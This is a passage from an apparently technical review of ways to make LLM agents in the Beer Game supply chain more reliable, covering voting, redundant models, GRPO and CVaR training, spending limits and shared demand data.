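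Votes can also scatter because an order can be any whole number, so the most common of ten answers may have only two or three votes. *DIANOIA* (2026) calls this answer fragmentation and reports that voting over five samples raised accuracy by only 2.0 percentage points on a set of programming problems. Taking the median instead would greatly reduce scatter around a single value. If the answers followed a bell curve, the median of 100 answers would vary only about an eighth as much as a single answer. The median would still be unstable if about half the answers were near 8 cases and the other half near 40.

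The results therefore fit a policy that is nearly undecided between different orders better than one that is consistently wrong. It may also be that voting steadies each decision, but the small remaining differences grow over 25 weeks. An experimenter could check by repeating the 100-answer vote 30 times on one fixed situation. If the winning orders agreed, the spread would have to come from those differences growing over the game. Long and colleagues show the spread of orders after voting but not how the votes were split, so their results do not settle the question.

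### A million small steps without an error

Voting worked very well for Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. A separate call to GPT-4.1 mini chose each move, and the system collected answers until one move was k votes ahead of every other. If the right move has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

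1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If p is 0.999, a vote with k = 2 goes wrong about once in a million steps, so the whole solution has a 65% chance of containing an error. Raising k to 3 reduces the error rate to about once in a billion steps and that chance to 0.1%. Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3 and completed the puzzle without a mistake.

The same formula shows that voting can lower accuracy. If p is 0.45, the right answer wins only 35% of the time with k = 3 and 12% with k = 10. *DIANOIA* reports that voting lowered accuracy in competition mathematics from 70.0% to 56.7% because the model was usually wrong on many of the problems.

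Several conditions that helped in the puzzle are missing from the Beer Game:

- The prompt contained a complete strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. Long and colleagues gave their agents no ordering rule.
- Each step had exactly one right move. In the Beer Game, 8 and 9 cases may both be reasonable orders.
- The right move was by far the most likely, with errors in roughly one answer in a thousand.
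- Errors seldom coincided. In two passes over 10,000 randomly chosen steps, the model got no step wrong twice.

The last condition held only partly in the full run. The first two votes were both wrong more often than they would be if errors were independent, and one step took 18 rounds of voting. The researchers reduced these joint errors by discarding answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since such answers tended to come from confused reasoning.

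Meyerson and colleagues claim success at executing a plan, not at finding one. If a firm put a good ordering rule in the prompt, the LLM would only have to execute it, and voting would then probably make its orders steadier. But a short program could calculate the same orders without an LLM, just as one can solve the Towers of Hanoi.

Adding more votes cannot correct an answer that the model usually gets wrong. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) proves that, as votes are added, the failure rate approaches the share of cases in which a single answer is more likely to be wrong than right, plus half the share in which it is equally likely to be either. Mixing models helps only to the extent that their errors differ. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) estimates that, for a model that is right 80% of the time, unlimited votes across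 model families would still leave 21% to 90% of its errors.

### Redundant models and a shared input

Tunctürk and colleagues tested a vote between three different models on their chemical hazard pages. On the substances with several hazard statements, GPT-5 mini made no mistakes, Gemini 2.5 Flash made 7 in 69 runs, and the small Qwen2.5-VL-3B made 30 in 70. The vote corrected 36 of these 37 mistakes. It missed one when a Gemini call failed for technical reasons, leaving only two models to vote.

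Still, GPT-5 mini alone did slightly better than the vote. If the two weaker models failed independently, both would fail on about 4% of these pages and could then outvote the best model. Tunctürk and colleagues estimate an overall failure rate of 0.05% to 3.6% for GPT-5 mini and 3.6% to 6.2% for the three together, but with only nine substances, that difference is uncertain. Redundancy is useful when a firm does not know which model is best, or when the best one sometimes fails where the others succeed.

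The program that combines the answers can also fail. If it does so with probability v, and at least two models fail with probability m, the system fails with probability

v + (1 − v) × m

which can never be less than v. With v at 5%, the estimate for the three models rises to between 8.3% and 10.8%, about the same as for Gemini alone.

Redundant agents also cannot correct an error in the input they share. If an earlier agent saves the wrong web page, all three models may read it correctly and give the same wrong answer. Tunctürk and colleagues argue this from the system's structure but did not test it, since they gave every model the correct page. In a supply chain, three wholesaler agents that receive a mistaken order for 40 cases all have the same false evidence of demand. An agent that also saw customer sales could detect the mistake, so an independent source of information would help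 more than extra votes.

### Training by comparing whole games

Long and colleagues changed the policy itself with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. All four agents use the same model, and each training step works as follows:

1. The current model plays G complete games with randomly generated demand.
2. Each order receives a reward r, which is minus the costs from that week to the end of the game.
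3. A program compares the reward with those for the same agent and week in the other games.
4. The program adjusts the model to make orders with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

The comparison in the third step gives each order an advantage:

advantage = (r − average r in the group) / (standard deviation of r in the group + ε)

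where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the wholesaler's orders in week 10 of four games lead to later costs of 200, 250, 250 and 500. The average is 300 and the standard deviation is about 117, so the advantages are +0.85, +0.43, +0.43 and −1.71. The method needs no separate model to predict future costs, which would be hard to learn here because each agent sees only part of the chain and deliveries are delayed.

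For Qwen-3 4B, training reduced the mean cost of a 25-week game from 1,585 to 952, the coefficient of variation from 26% to 13%, and the highest cost in 30 runs from 2,847 to 1,353. No trained agent ordered 100 cases or more in any week. This is the best evidence that much of the original instability came from a policy that training can change. The trained agents are still far from ideal. Under the assumptions used earlier, their mean cost is about six times what it would have been if each agent had simply passed on its incoming order.

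Nothing in the training objective gives extra weight to the worst games. Dividing by the standard deviation even limits how much a disastrous game can count, because no advantage in a group of G games can fall below −√(G − 1), however large the loss. If the fourth cost in the example were 50,000 instead of 500, its advantage would change only from −1.71 to −1.73. The highest cost fell in this experiment because the whole distribution became lower and narrower. Thirty runs are also too few to rule out a failure that occurs in several per cent of games.

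The test used the standard demand path, in which demand changes only once. During training, demand varied randomly every week around an average of between 5 and 20 cases. Success on an unfamiliar pattern is encouraging, but this pattern is calmer than the training data. The result does not show how the trained agents would cope with a second surge, a sudden fall or a supplier that stops delivering.

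### Shared and separate training

Long and colleagues also trained a separate model for each stage on that stage's own costs. Orders remained erratic, and the average cost was higher than without training. They take this as evidence that agents need feedback on the costs of the whole system.

However, the successful training also based rewards on each agent's own costs. Long and colleagues tried four rewards, which counted either the whole chain's costs or one agent's, over either the entire game or only the weeks after the order. They report results for the reward that worked best, which counted each agent's own costs after the order. The main difference between the two experiments is therefore that the successful one trained a single model on the experience of all four stages.

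With the same number of games, a shared model has four times as many decisions to learn from as each of four separate models. It also learns about orders as both a supplier and a customer. Separate models have to adapt to one another while all of them are changing. Any of these differences could explain the result. Testing whether the reward needs to include costs from the whole chain would require comparing the two kinds of reward with the same model arrangement. The answer matters to independent firms, which might agree to train a shared model but not to reveal their total costs.

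### Training on the worst outcomes

A firm that worries about rare losses could train on CVaR, the average loss in a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1% of runs. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how to do this for an LLM. It uses Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, but training changes the policy as well as the threshold at which the tail starts. If the tail is the worst 1%, the amount by which each loss exceeds the threshold is multiplied by 100, and losses below the threshold add nothing.

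The CVaR threshold moves as the model changes, so a game that costs 1,300 may lie outside the tail early in training and inside it later. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) therefore treats CVaR as a non-linear objective and generalizes GRPO to handle it.

Training on the tail takes more data because most games provide little information about how to avoid the worst ones. A group of eight games has only a 7.7% chance of including any from the worst 1%. To get ten such games per training step, the firm would have to play 1,000 games on average, which involves 100,000 decisions for a chain of four agents over 25 weeks. Getting ten from the worst 1 in 10,000 would take 100,000 games on average. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) attributes the difficulty of controlling CVaR to the rarity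 of the events that determine it. Restarting games from dangerous situations could supply more bad outcomes, but the firm would then have to correct for how often those situations really occur.

Liu and colleagues trained one model that lets the user choose the size of the tail after training. It performed about as well as models each trained for a single size. Their experiments concern harmful text, not linked decisions, and use models with at most 8 billion parameters.

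Tail-based methods are more practical when an LLM writes a program that then makes the decisions, because the program can run on thousands of cases with little compute. *Robustness Starts with the Objective* (2026) compares each new program with an existing one on the same inputs and selects for a low CVaR of the difference. On the worst 5% of inputs, the selected programs improved on the existing ones by 46% to 62% more than programs selected by the 95th percentile. In 24 of 35 attempts, the method certified with 99% confidence that the tail would improve on inputs like those in the test.

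### A limit on spending

Long and colleagues also limited each agent's total spending to twice the total customer demand. This limit requires no training and works even with a model that a firm can only rent. The table shows the results for Qwen-3 4B over 25 weeks. The mean and highest costs with the limit were calculated from the reported reductions of 22% and 45%.

| Set-up | Mean cost | Coefficient of variation | Highest cost in 30 runs |
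|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| Spending limit | about 1,240 | 12% | about 1,570 |
| Shared training | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

The limit reduced relative variation as much as training did, and achieved most of the fall in the highest cost without changing the model. Adding the limit to the trained model brought only small further gains. In the 20-week games, a budget reduced mean costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini, 39% for GPT-4o mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, but only 3% for Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, which already ordered cautiously.

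Customers buy 184 cases in 25 weeks, so if each case uses one unit of the budget, an agent can order up to 368. It could still order 300 of them in a single week, but the budget limits the total loss. No stage can hold much more than 368 cases, or owe more than its customer could order, so a whole game cannot cost more than about 33,000. This limit is far above any cost in the table, but it holds however badly the model behaves, and a tester needs a known maximum to bound the CVaR.

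A budget can also limit risk instead of money. In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) set a single risk budget for all the steps of a run, giving more weight to the worst possible outcomes. They tested this method against attacks on agents.

### Setting a limit when demand is unknown

The experimenters knew the total demand before the game began, but a firm has only a forecast. If the firm expects customers to buy 184 cases and sets the limit at 368, but customers want 500, the limit guarantees a shortage.

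A limit could instead be based on recent orders, but the limits can then grow from stage to stage, as orders do in the bullwhip effect. Suppose customers buy 8 cases and each stage may order up to twice what its own customer ordered. The retailer may then order 16, the wholesaler 32, the distributor 64 and the factory 128. If every stage may instead order up to twice what the final customers buy, the limit is 16 for all of them. This requires shared sales data, and it slows the response to a real change. After a lasting rise of 4 cases a week, the factory must brew 48 extra cases to keep stocks throughout the chain at their old level, which would take six weeks at 8 extra cases a week.

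Long and colleagues warn that a tight limit may stop agents from responding to a real shock. Their test could not measure this harm because the standard demand path never justifies a very large order. To see how large the harm could be, suppose a retailer normally buys and sells 8 cases a week, has no spare stock and may order at most 16. The agent asks for 60.

If the order is correct and customers want 60 cases in the week it arrives, the limit leaves the retailer 44 cases short. The retailer can make up only 8 cases a week, so the backlog costs 144 in total. If the order is a mistake and nothing blocks it, the retailer has 52 cases too many and pays 98 to hold them while it stops ordering and sells them. Counting only the retailer's costs, blocking the order is worthwhile only if the chance that it is a mistake exceeds 144/(144 + 98), or about 60%. The threshold would be lower if we also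 counted the cost to suppliers who take the mistaken order for real demand.

The right limit therefore depends on how often the agent's unusual requests are wrong. A firm can learn this only by recording those requests and checking them later. Until it has that record, it could send large orders to a person instead of rejecting them.

Another option is to let the LLM adjust a standard ordering rule's recommendation, but only up to a limit. On the 1,320 inventory problems used in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.494 when it decided alone and 0.538 when it could revise a rule's recommendation. *SabreAgent* (2026) reports a score of 0.445 for the rule alone. An LLM can evidently improve on a rule in these problems, so a very narrow limit would lose some of that benefit. But the scores are averages, and the LLM could override the rule completely, so they do not show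 which limit would prevent the worst orders.

### Live demand and past demand

Long and colleagues added a central program that showed current customer demand to all four agents, not just the retailer, without making decisions for them. The table gives the mean costs of the 20-week games.

| Model | No measure | Live demand | Budget | Live demand and budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,765 | 1,608 | 1,596 |
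| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 | 1,559 | 1,235 | 1,063 |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 728 | 678 | 708 | 652 |

Live demand reduced the mean for every model, by 7% to 25% in the table and by 38% for GPT-4o mini. If relative variation stayed the same, the 18% reduction for GPT-5 mini is less than twice its standard error, so it could be chance. Once GPT-5 mini had a budget, live demand made almost no further difference, perhaps because both measures prevent the same excessive orders.

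Adding five weeks of past demand and an analysis of its volatility had mixed effects. The cost for GPT-4o mini fell by 69%, much more than with live demand alone. The more advanced models did worse than with live demand alone, and Long and colleagues suggest that the extra material distracted them. Data on stock and beer in transit did little for the LLM agents but seem to be more useful to people. According to *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Croson and Donohue found that sharing stock information reduced the effect in human teams but did not eliminate it.

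A firm should therefore test each kind of information with the model it plans to use. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* also reports that sharing information improved coordination between LLM agents and reduced the harm from agents that pursued their own interests. But a shared feed creates a common cause of failure, since one wrong demand figure would reach all four agents in the same week.

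The following table compares the measures.

| Measure | What it changes | What it needs | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting over one model's answers | Removes sampling noise when one answer is clearly ahead | Several calls per decision and a right answer that is the most likely one | That it steadies ordering agents, since 100 answers did not |
| Voting between different models | Protects against the weakest model | Errors that differ, a reliable voting program and a correct input | That it beats the best single model |
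| Shared training with GRPO | Changes the ordering policy at all stages | Access to the model, a simulator and experience from every stage | Performance on other demand paths and the frequency of rare disasters |
| Separate training at each stage | Changes each stage's policy on its own | Access to the model and local costs | Any benefit, since costs rose in the one test |
| Training on CVaR | Gives more weight to the worst runs | Many more runs, or a way to produce bad ones | That it works for a chain of LLM agents |
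| Spending limit | Caps total orders and therefore the maximum loss | A forecast of total demand | The cost of blocking justified orders |
| Live demand data | Lets every stage see what customers buy | A shared and accurate data feed | Its effect on variation and on the worst runs |
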